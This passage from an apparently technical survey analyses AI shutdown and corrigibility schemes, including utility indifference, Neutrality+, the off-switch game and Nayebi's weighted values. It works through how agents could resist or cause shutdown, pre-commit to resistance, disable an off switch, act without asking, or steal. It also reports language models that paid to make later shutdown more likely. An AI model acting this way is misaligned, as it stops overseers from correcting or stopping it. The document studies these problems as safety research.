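In the following calculation, added here, early shutdown is worth 0, and continuing is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Before the toss, the agent can build the arm that presses the button on tails, which doesn't change these values. After the toss, it can interfere with the button, which subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome whether shutdown is early or late.

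| When the agent chooses | Option | Value given early shutdown | Value given late shutdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Watch | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Before the toss | Build the arm | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After heads | Leave the button alone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After heads | Make a press less likely | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| After tails | Leave the button alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After tails | Make a press more likely | −1 | −1 | −2 |

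After the toss, the agent leaves the button alone whichever way the coin landed. An agent with a fixed compensation would have given up as much as 5 to block or cause a press.

Before the toss, the agent builds the arm, because late shutdown then happens only on heads. An agent that follows Neutrality+ disregards how likely each length is, but not what each length implies about the coin. The agent with the 2015 balancing term builds the arm for the same reason, while a causally indifferent agent gains nothing by building it.

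If the agent acts as though late shutdown had probability w, it would pay up to 5w for the arm. This price is 2.5 when the agent treats the two lengths as equally likely, and it approaches 5, the figure for the 2015 term, as w approaches 1.

Suppose that presses are at first independent of the state, and that the agent can make its shutdown depend on a signal it will receive. It does best by continuing only after the most favourable signal. Its gain at the late length is then the expected value of continuing after that signal, minus the average value of continuing. A finer signal can raise this gain but cannot lower it.

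In the three-state example, continuing is worth 6, 2 and 5 in s1, s2 and s3, an average of 13/3. Learning whether the state is in {s1, s2} or is s3 made control of the button worthless to an agent with the best-fitting compensation. A neutral agent gains 5 − 13/3 = 2/3 at the late length by using that signal to time its shutdown, and 6 − 13/3 = 5/3 by using the exact state. News that passes the market test can therefore still give this agent a reason to make arrangements in advance. The agent has no such reason only if the news leaves the expected value of continuing unchanged.

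Thornley acknowledges that Neutrality+ encourages managing the news, and works through a similar case. An agent earns $1 at each of the first two steps. If a coin lands one way, the agent can earn another $3 at the third step, but operators will probably shut it down before then. If the coin lands the other way, it runs for the third step but earns nothing. (The paper switches heads and tails partway through, but its figures fit this reading.) Without interfering, the agent expects $2 given early shutdown and $2.50 given late shutdown. Building a robot in advance to resist shutdown if the coin lands the first way raises the second figure to $3.33 and leaves the first unchanged, so the agent builds it.

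Thornley argues that this is unlikely to cause serious problems in practice. The problem arises only if the agent can bind itself in advance, because after the toss it won't pay to resist. Binding itself also has a cost. If the robot costs $1, the two figures fall to 1 and 2.33, and the agent doesn't build it.

How much this helps depends on the price and on the scale. With equal weights, the agent would build any robot that cost less than about 42 cents. If the late length had a weight of 0.95, the limit would be about 79 cents. Programmers who want an agent to make long-term investments have reason to give late shutdown a large weight, and this also makes the agent willing to pay more for the robot. (These limits are added calculations.)

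Thornley also expects the agent's schemes to be easy to notice. Given a choice between a secret robot for $1 and an obvious one for 50 cents, the agent chooses the obvious one, even if that makes immediate shutdown 99% likely. If a secret method is the cheapest, the agent will probably commit itself to shutting down at once after all but the very best news. Thornley calls this fairly benign. It is safer than resisting shutdown, but an agent that shuts down after most news isn't very useful, and causing the shutdown button to be pressed violates the 2015 desiderata.

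If an agent resists shutdown and survives, that can be evidence that it is powerful. Suppose the paperclip agent therefore expects to make 10 paperclips in total if it resists and shutdown comes late. As before, it expects 0 if it resists and shutdown comes early, and if it allows shutdown it expects 1 with early shutdown and 3 with late shutdown. Neutrality doesn't decide between the two options, but with equal weights Neutrality+ favours resisting, by 10 to 4. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little into resisting. In the paper's example, this raises its chance of a late shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%. His answer depends on the agent interpreting the evidence this way, which nobody has tested.

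Ignoring the probability of shutdown also makes the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's cases, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down early. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, so it cuts the user's expected earnings from $100 to $3. The agent steals anyway, because stealing earns an extra dollar whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley proposes shutting the agent down, which it does not resist, and retraining it to care about the law.

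### Would trade complete the agent's preferences?

Preferential gaps raise an old worry that an agent without a single utility function must waste resources or be exploited. In 2019, John Wentworth gave an example of an agent that does neither. It keeps anchovy pizza if it has anchovy and mushroom pizza if it has mushroom, and never trades one for the other. It is like a committee of an anchovy lover and a mushroom lover, each of whom can veto a trade. A market is similar because trades need the consent of everyone involved, so it can avoid exploitation without maximising any single utility function.

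Wentworth later withdrew the argument. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, credit Nate Soares with the objection that the committee's members would sign contracts with each other. The original model let them trade goods directly but not agree on future trades. With contracts, the committee would come to act as if it had one utility function, so an agent with incomplete preferences would tend to complete them by modifying itself or making commitments.

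An added example shows how this could affect shutdown. One committee member cares only about what happens if shutdown is late, and the other only about what happens if it is early. A fair coin determines how much each kind of shutdown is worth:

| Coin | Shutdown by default | Worth of late shutdown to the first member | Worth of early shutdown to the second member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Early | 10 | 1 |
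| Tails | Late | 1 | 10 |

If each member can veto any interference, both expect 0.5. If they agree before the toss to reverse the default, both expect 5. They therefore sign a contract to reverse it, and the agent delays its shutdown on heads and hastens it on tails. The contract links the two outcomes of the toss, much as a missing asset would in an incomplete market.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) disputes the claim that incomplete preferences lead to waste. Petersen presents theorems meant to show that an agent with preferential gaps need not follow a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one it ranks below another it could have followed. On this view, the agent itself must prefer committing to a contract over what it would otherwise have done, and it isn't enough that imaginary committee members would like the contract.

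The contract in the example passes that test if the agent prefers whatever all the members prefer. But an agent that chose among whole plans at the start would then pick the same plan without a contract. It would avoid the dominated strategy by deciding in advance to interfere with its shutdown. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes a related complaint about "trammelling", in which an agent's choices gradually rule out options that its preferential gaps had left open. The commenter says Petersen's proposal just moves all the trammelling to the first step.

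A neutral agent would accept the contract too, because with it the agent gets a trajectory worth 10 instead of 1, whether shutdown is early or late. This is another case of managing the news. Thornley concedes that neutral agents can prefer one lottery to another but reverse that preference when each has an even chance of being replaced by a third. This makes them vulnerable in principle to money pumps, series of trades that leave an agent worse off for certain, and could give them a reason to modify their preferences. The replies are the same as before: modification is difficult and takes resources, the method that takes the fewest is likely to be obvious, and the agent could hardly do better than to make itself shut down after all but the best news.

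Writing and enforcing contracts also takes time and money, and bargaining theory shows that rational parties with private information sometimes fail to make deals that would benefit them all. Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion may therefore be too strong even for real committees.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Thornley doesn't need the preferential gaps to last in practice. Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences over all lotteries with the same possible lengths, and Thornley expects a deployed agent to face only choices of that kind. The gaps matter in training, where they lead the agent to ignore the probabilities of different lengths. Completing its preferences in this way gives the agent a reason to want commitments like the arm, but no general reason to want late shutdown.

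### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to train for POST and tested it on simple agents that collect coins in a grid. The agent plays the same game several times in a row. In round i, its reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is its score, m is the highest score possible for the length it chose, k is the number of lengths available, n is how many times it has already chosen that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of having more time. The other factor lowers the reward for a length that the agent has chosen too often.

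Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose late shutdown in both of the first two rounds. In the third round, the factor is 0.9 for late shutdown and about 1.11 for early shutdown. If the agent had chosen each length once, the factor would be 1 for both lengths. The agent does best by spreading its choices across lengths and doing as well as it can at whichever length it chooses.

The experimenters measure neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality here is how randomly an agent chooses between lengths, from 0 if it always chooses the same length to 1 if it chooses all of them equally often. Usefulness is the share of the available score that the agent achieves for the length it chose. The grid agents learned to do well on both.

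*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* extends the method to larger agents and to language models. The experimenters revised the paper in October 2026 after finding that the order of the options partly explained some of their earlier language-model results. They reran those tests with bigger models, randomised the order, and had the models reason before answering.

Agents trained with deep reinforcement learning scored about 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, depending on the algorithm, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents were also 11% and 17% more useful than the ordinary-reward agents in grids they hadn't seen. The experimenters had not expected the gain in usefulness, and suggest that random choice stops the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

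The training set for language models had 2,048 prompts about tasks such as analysing a dataset. In a typical prompt, the model can choose shutdown after 50,000 steps with an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with one scoring 9 or 7. A model that satisfies POST should choose at random between the options scoring 5 and 9, and avoid those scoring 3 and 7.

The more important test is whether this training makes models unwilling to accept lower scores in exchange for a better chance of later shutdown, a choice they never practised. In one prompt, a legal brief would score 3 if shutdown comes early (65% probability) and 9 if it comes late (35%). The model can write a script that changes these probabilities to 25% and 75%, but the work suffers and the scores fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late,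 so a neutral agent would decline. A follow-up test used prompts where interfering raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

The table compares models trained for POST with models given the same training under an ordinary reward:

| Model | Neutrality score: ordinary, POST | Paid for later shutdown: ordinary, POST | Same, when the gain was small: ordinary, POST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03, 0.80 | 87%, 68% | 71%, 45% |
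| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02, 0.76 | 98%, 93% | 91%, 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06, 0.65 | 86%, 66% | 76%, 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04, 0.88 | 94%, 75% | 93%, 71% |

Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or higher in every trained model. The training taught the models to choose lengths at random, and some of this carried over to the new test. But all four still gave something up to make later shutdown more likely in at least about two-thirds of their answers. They did so less often when there was less to gain, whereas a neutral agent would refuse however much the expected score rose. The models seem to give the expected score less weight rather than ignore the probabilities of the lengths.

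Random answering does not explain the whole effect. It could move the rate towards 50% but not below it, and two models fell below 50% in the follow-up test. Raising the randomness of the untrained Qwen model's answers changed its rate by at most about two percentage points before many of the answers became unreadable. The trained models also chose sensibly in other cases. They rarely interfered when doing so lowered both the expected score and the score at each length, and they almost never gave up score for earlier shutdown.

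One of the control tests is close to the case of the coin and the arm. In it, models could take an action that made early shutdown more likely but improved the score for a given length. Models trained for POST took it 92% to 98% of the time, as Neutrality requires, and models trained with an ordinary reward took it about 99% of the time. The prompts stated the scores, so the models did not have to discover that tying shutdown to bad news could improve their scores. The experimenters plan to test agents in more complex environments, where such opportunities might arise.

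## Deference from uncertainty: the off-switch game

An agent that had a positive reason to let humans control its off switch would need neither compensation nor preferential gaps. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes such an agent. Its only goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is unsure what that is. It treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence that its plan was bad.

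The agent has a plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets the plan go ahead or switches the agent off. The plan is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

A rational person who knows U allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), while the best the agent can do alone is the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain from deferring is the difference between these:

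Δ = min{E[U⁺], E[U⁻]}.

Here U⁺ is U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, and U⁻ is −U when U is negative and 0 otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob defers by asking Alice first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

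If Rob is nearly sure that Alice will like the hotel, the advantage almost disappears. The last row of the table, added here, shows what happens when Rob knows the value exactly.

| What Rob believes the booking is worth | Book at once | Defer to Alice | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Anything from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Exactly 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

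This arrangement uses no compensation. In the terms used for the other schemes (a translation added by this report), the raw gap is U and the compensation is zero, so the residual gap is −U, which is hardly ever zero. Rob leaves the switch alone because Alice presses it only when the residual gap is positive, which is when Rob would want her to. His reason to wait depends entirely on the connection between her press and the value of the plan. If the switch went off at random, waiting could at best equal the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare these ties to the indifference that Soares and colleagues obtained.

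### What remains once the agent knows

When Rob knows that the booking is worth 50, it is indifferent between booking and asking only if Alice is certain to answer correctly. If she mistakenly refused 5% of the time, asking would be worth 47.5 and Rob would book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that is certain what the person wants finds deferring optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

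Learning can reduce the expected gain from deferring even before the agent reaches certainty. This report adds the following argument. Δ is the smaller of two averages, which makes it a concave function of the agent's beliefs. By Jensen's inequality, a signal can lower the expected gain from deferring but can't raise it. Suppose Rob, starting from the first row, learns whether the booking is worth more or less than 10. If it is worth more, asking gains nothing. If it is worth less, Rob would do nothing without asking, and asking gains 1 because there is a 20% chance that the booking is worth between 0 and 10. The expected gain falls from 8 to 0.5.

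Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give an exact threshold for one standard case. The agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the person makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The parameter β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With σ² = 1 and β = 1, the agent defers when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If further evidence reduces σ² to 0.25, it defers only when μ is between −0.125 and 0.125.

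Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where the agent learns a person's tastes from examples, such as which of two risottos the person prefers. They also add a penalty for communicating. An agent without uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, because asking incurs the penalty and gives it no new information. In 1,000 simulated cases with 30 noisy comparisons each, an agent that kept only a single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred, while agents that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

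Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that keeping an agent permanently unsure would worsen its choices if it had more uncertainty than the evidence warrants. In their simulations, the loss was greater when the agent had more options. They also acknowledge that their result assumes the person's decision is the only source of information about U. If the agent found another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. For this reason, *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture".

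The incentive is easy to calculate in the hotel example. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, and Rob could find out the exact value of the booking from her diary. Deferring is worth 0.98 × 18 − 0.02 × 8 = 17.48. Disabling the switch and reading the diary is worth 18, so Rob would pay up to 0.52 to do that instead. (The diary and its figures are added.)

### When each knows something the other doesn't

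In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The agent and the person each observe part of the state, then play as before. They share a payoff, and Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest average payoff.

In their main example, a person wants an agent to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The agent has obtained some code that is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

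| Person's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person answers as before, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best possible pair of policies, so an agent that shares the person's goals and is dealing with a perfectly rational person bypasses the switch half the time.

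If the agent asks only about modern code, a person who knows its policy can infer from the question that the code is modern. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) finds the same effect in a related model. If the agent in that model asks about good proposals as well as doubtful ones, the person can't tell them apart and may shut down the good ones.

Garber and colleagues' Proposition 4.3 covers the cases where one side knows at least as much as the other. If the agent's observations are redundant, meaning they reveal nothing about the state beyond what the person's observations reveal, some optimal pair of policies has the agent always wait. If the person's observations are redundant, some optimal pair has the agent never wait. Neither side needs to know the whole state. When observations take the form of partitions, the agent can always wait if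 the person's partition is at least as fine as the agent's. The forecast used to calculate a compensation had to meet the same requirement.

### How better information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that telling the person more, or telling the agent less, can make the agent defer less, though one might expect either change to make it defer more.

Amounts of information can be compared using a garbling, which is a rule that replaces each observation with another, possibly at random, without using any other knowledge of the state. One set of observations is less informative than another if garbling the second produces the first. For example, seeing only the first digit of a version number is a garbling of seeing the whole number, and so is hearing a report of the number that is right 80% of the time.

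With two players, the noise must be added to each player's observations separately, although both may use a shared random draw. Otherwise a garbling could pass information between them. Suppose a plan has a payoff of 2 if two hidden digits differ and −1 if they match, and the agent sees one digit while the person sees the other. The best average payoff is 3/4. A garbling that combined both digits and showed the person only whether they differed would discard information overall, but it would raise the best average payoff to 1.

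With garbling defined in this way, more informative observations never lower the best payoff that the two can achieve together. They can, however, lower the amount of deference. Proposition 4.9 shows this for a better-informed person, using a variant of the file-deletion game with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Person's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
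| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the person sees only the first digit of the version. On 2.0, the person should always agree. If the first digit is 1, the version is equally likely to be 1.0 or 1.1, so running the code is worth −1/2 on average with code A and −1 with code B. The person should therefore refuse. Given these answers, the payoffs across the three versions add up as follows:

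- With code A, waiting gives 3, and running the code at once gives 1 − 2 + 3 = 2.
- With code B, waiting gives 3, and running the code at once gives −5 + 3 + 3 = 1.

The agent waits in both cases, and the average payoff over all six states is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose the person sees the full version number. The person still agrees on 2.0, which leaves four possible policies for the other two versions:

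| Answer on 1.0 | Answer on 1.1 | Agent's best move with code A | Agent's best move with code B | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Wait or run | Wait or run | 1/2 |
| Agree | Refuse | Wait | Run | 5/6 |
| Refuse | Agree | Run | Wait | 4/3 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Wait | Wait | 1 |

The third policy is best. The person can now let code B run on 1.1, where it is worth 3, and stop it on 1.0, where it would lose 5. The same answers would be wrong for code A, blocking a gain of 1 and allowing a loss of 2, so the agent runs code A without asking. Although the person has learned more and the payoff has risen from 1 to 4/3, the agent asks half as often.

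By Proposition 4.11, an agent can defer less when it has less information. Suppose an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If it can tell whether the code has few, some or many bugs, it asks permission unless there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. Giving the agent slightly more room to send messages can also reduce deference, from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. However, an agent that can report everything it has seen can always wait at no loss.

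An agent that acts unasked in these games still serves the person's interests as measured by the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that its behavior matters anyway, because the payoff function may not capture everything people care about. This is a fair point, but it also undercuts the original game, where the agent defers only on the assumption that its goal is the person's own.

### Good's theorem and Neth's objections

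Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their result to a theorem about the value of information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose someone must choose an action f, and can first learn which cell C of a partition contains the true state. Then

Σ p(C) max_f E[f | C] ≥ max_f E[f],

where the sum runs over the cells. The left side is the value of learning before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the action that looks best now will still be available after any news. Good's theorem assumes that learning is free and changes neither the options nor the utilities. It also assumes that the person choosing maximises expected utility and is certain to update correctly, by conditionalising on what they learn.

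Neth's first objection is that an AI agent may not meet these assumptions, and so may not value learning. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or allow imprecise probabilities, and agents that follow them sometimes prefer to avoid free information because it might mislead them. People might want to build such agents, since many people are cautious in these ways. Even an agent that maximises expected utility may doubt that it will update correctly, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth argues that if an agent gives any positive probability to updating wrongly, it should turn down free information in some situations.

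This objection has less force against the original game than against Good's theorem. The reason, which this report adds, is that if Alice knows what the booking is worth and Rob is bound by her answer, deferring yields max(U, 0), which in every state is at least as much as booking or doing nothing. This holds whatever Rob's attitude to risk, and Rob doesn't need to update. The objection starts to matter when Alice's answers may be wrong, or when Rob can decide again after hearing them.

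Neth's second objection is that the answers may be wrong. Rob may mishear Alice, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, and Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Neth calculates that Rob does better by booking without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2%.

The general condition, derived here, is that deferring beats acting at once only if

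ε < E[U⁻]/(E[U⁺] + E[U⁻]).

For the nearly certain Rob, this is 0.5/41, or 1.2%. For the Rob who thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60, it is 8/26, or about 31%. If Alice is wrong 5% of the time, Rob asks in the second case but not in the first. News that makes Rob more confident can therefore stop it from deferring to Alice, even though she is as reliable as before.

Rob meets all of Good's assumptions in this example and still values information. Deferring gives him information but also commits him to doing what Alice says. If ε is 2%, deferring is worth 39.68, while hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book no matter what she said.

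One could reply that an agent should overrule people who are probably mistaken. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues, who found that an agent acting on a person's underlying preferences can do better than one that follows the person's literal orders. Neth accepts that it is reasonable for Rob to overrule Alice if his initial probabilities are reasonable. However, the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify the right goal, and specifying the right initial probabilities is presumably just as hard. An agent with strange initial probabilities could be confident about a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange, and carry it out without asking.

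### Ranking deference above the task

Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a goal in its own right. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

1. Deference is +1 if the agent waits for the person, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
2. Switch access is a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
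3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution is a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved, again compared with doing nothing.
5. Task utility is the ordinary goal, which must lie between −B and B.

The weights, α₁ to α₅, decrease down the list. They must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c is the size of the smallest possible caution penalty other than zero. These gaps ensure that no gain on the task can make up for a failure of deference, honesty or caution. Nayebi proves that in the one-round game, every optimal policy waits for the person, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. Within those limits, it does as well as it can on the task.

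In the file-deletion game, B is 5. The values c = 0.5 and weights of 100, 60, 50, 40 and 1, added here as an example, satisfy the conditions. With these values, running legacy code without asking raises the expected task utility by 1.5 but lowers the deference term by 200, so the agent asks. If it could only ask, the average payoff would fall from 7/4 to 1. But Nayebi's agent can also send messages, and if it truthfully reports which code it has, the person can run exactly the code that works, and the average payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

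Nayebi presents the scheme partly as an answer to Garber and colleagues, since it makes the agent wait regardless of how information is divided between it and the person. The agent also waits for a person who often makes mistakes, which answers Neth's second objection. The deference term doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty, the person's reliability or the plan's value, so learning more about the plan doesn't weaken the agent's incentive to wait.

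The agent still has a preference about the answer. After it has proposed a plan, its task utility is usually higher with one reply than with the other, so a residual gap remains. It can't lie or block the switch to get the reply it prefers, but it can choose which truths to tell, and silence counts as truthful. Nayebi relies on the caution term to prevent misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. If the outcome is reversible and the task utility is flawed, nothing in the five terms obviously stops the agent from leaving out a drawback. (This limitation is an added observation.)

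Waiting does not guarantee good results either, since Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still leave people worse off. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi uses two of Carey and Everitt's conditions, that the overseer is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless on average.

The guarantees also cover agents that have learned the five utilities imperfectly. In one round, the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the agent's combined error, and the constant shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. With the weights above, the constant is 0.14, so a combined error of 0.1 gives a failure probability of at most 1.4%.

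A further theorem extends the bound to many rounds and to subagents, which inherit the same five utilities. However, its conditions turn out to be very restrictive. They require the caution margin, cα₄ − 2Bα₅, to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin is always less than α₄, and the required gaps make M more than 4.5α₄. Together these imply that γ must be below 0.1. The theorem thus covers only agents that value a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now, which excludes almost any agent that plans ahead. (The bound on γ is derived here and is not in Nayebi's paper.)

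Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent will ever misbehave once an attacker has changed its values, although a procedure can efficiently check its behaviour over a limited number of steps. Nayebi does not offer the framework as a ready-made solution for current language models, which would have to learn each of the five utilities.

### Two agents, each with an off switch

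Agents that would each defer when alone may not defer when they interact. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for human approval, each gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2. Each system would wait if the other were switched off, since waiting would then be worth 5 and acting 4. When both are running, there are two stable outcomes, in which either both wait or both act. If a system learns that its rival is about to act, it will therefore act too, even if it has learned nothing new about what its own people want.

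Agrawal and colleagues prove that if single agents defer, groups of them do too, provided the effects of their actions simply add up. Even a small departure from additivity can stop an agent from deferring. For example, with σ² = 1 and β = 1, an agent that values its action at 0.4 on average defers. If the two agents' actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, its action is worth 0.55 when the other agent acts, and it stops deferring.

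Nayebi's ranking would make both systems in the cable example wait, because the reward for waiting does not depend on what the other system does. But if only one country adopted it, that country's system would wait while its rival acted, and would get 2 instead of 3. The country would then have a reason to lower the weight on deference. Nayebi does not consider this case.

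## What the schemes share and what robustness costs

Each scheme relies on a partition of the possibilities and can fail when the agent learns or arranges something that cuts across that partition. The comparison below is this report's own synthesis and uses a fixed compensation as the baseline.

| Scheme | What it balances or ranks | Over which partition | What upsets it | What the agent then does | What the scheme gives up |
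|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compensation | Pressed and unpressed cases | All states in one cell | News about the raw gap | Prevents the press after good news, causes it after bad news | Lasting indifference |
| Armstrong's random event | The event's two outcomes | One cell per history | A press that depends on facts outside the history | Prevents or causes the press | Preparation for shutdown, sound bets on the event |
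| The balancing term of Soares and colleagues | Pressed and unpressed cases | One cell per first action | News that arrives together with the press | Causes the press after bad news, prevents it after good news | Obedient successors, sound bets on the press |
| Hidden triggers | Two goals, at fixed odds | Which trigger fired | Proof that neither fired | Stops caring | Upkeep of the ordinary button, sound bets on the press |
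| Compensation from the agent's forecast | Value of continuing and of shutdown | The forecast's cells | Facts that the agent knows and the forecast omits | Prevents or causes the press | Preparation for shutdown, any real stake in the mechanism |
| Thornley's Neutrality+ | Outcomes of the same length | One cell per length | News that the agent can plan around in advance | Arranges early shutdown after bad news, or resistance after good news | Attention to how likely shutdown is |
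| The off-switch game | Acting against asking | The agent's cells, compared with the person's | Confidence, or private information | Acts without asking | Deference from a confident agent |

The schemes that rely on compensation can fail in both directions, because the residual gaps in a cell cancel only while the agent can't tell that cell's states apart. An agent with the 2015 term or Neutrality+ can also choose in advance which states go into each average.

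The hidden triggers and the off-switch game don't use compensation, so new information has no such balance to upset. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) traces the agent's deference to its confidence in its own decision and in the human's, either of which new information can change.

Several of the more robust schemes (hidden triggers, neutrality and the 2015 term) also leave the true chance of a press out of the agent's calculations. This protects the agent from many kinds of news, but it can't judge a bet that depends on that chance.

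### Northland and Southland

Audere (2023) proves that some such loss is unavoidable, in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*. The proof concerns an agent with a utility function U and an event P, such as a button press, to which the agent should be indifferent. It uses two conditions:

1. Weak indifference: if action A has higher expected utility than action B given that P happens, and also given that P doesn't happen, the agent prefers A.
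2. Sane pure bets: if A and B make P equally likely and A has higher expected utility, the agent prefers A.

Weak indifference means that the agent won't accept a worse result in both cases, press and no press, just to change their probabilities. This matches the desiderata that the agent should neither prevent nor cause a press. The condition on bets matches the desideratum that the agent should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

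In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war and exactly one will win. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is persuasive and urges the king he visits to surrender, so that king's country has only a 10% chance of winning. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays nothing. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting, because such a bet is heresy there.

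In the names of the four actions, the first letter is the courier's destination and the second is the country the agent bets on.

| Action | Chance that Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| SN | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The two conditions imply four preferences:

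- NS over NN, because the courier's destination is the same and 0.8 is more than 0.1 (sane pure bets).
- SS over NS, because SS pays 0.1 more whichever country wins (weak indifference).
- SN over SS, because the destination is again the same and 0.8 is more than 0.1 (sane pure bets).
- NN over SN, because NN pays 0.1 more whichever country wins (weak indifference).

The agent therefore prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN. No utility function can represent these circular preferences, since each action would need a higher utility than itself. Audere adds that one can build a similar problem for any utility function that doesn't value all outcomes equally. The result matters even if the agent never meets a courier, because it shows that no general method of building agents can guarantee both conditions and avoid circular preferences in every situation.

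Audere shows that a seemingly different kind of indifference leads back to weak indifference. Under this condition, the agent only has to be indifferent between two actions when they have the same expected utility given P and the same expected utility given not-P. Suppose A has higher expected utility than B in both cases, and consider an action C with A's expected utilities in those cases and B's probability of P. The agent prefers C to B by the condition on bets and is indifferent between A and C, so it prefers A to B. A commenter asked how to construct C. The agent may have no such action available, so the argument needs preferences that extend to hypothetical actions.

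### Why indifference leads to bad bets

Every agent with consistent preferences must break the cycle somewhere. The following calculations, which are not Audere's, show where three kinds of agent break it. In them, Northland's victory represents the button not being pressed.

| Agent | Ranking | Expected utility of its choice | Preferences it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | NS and SN tie, above NN and SS | 0.8 | SS over NS, NN over SN |
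| Has the 2015 term, so counts only the unpressed case | NN, SN, SS, NS | 0.1 | NS over NN |
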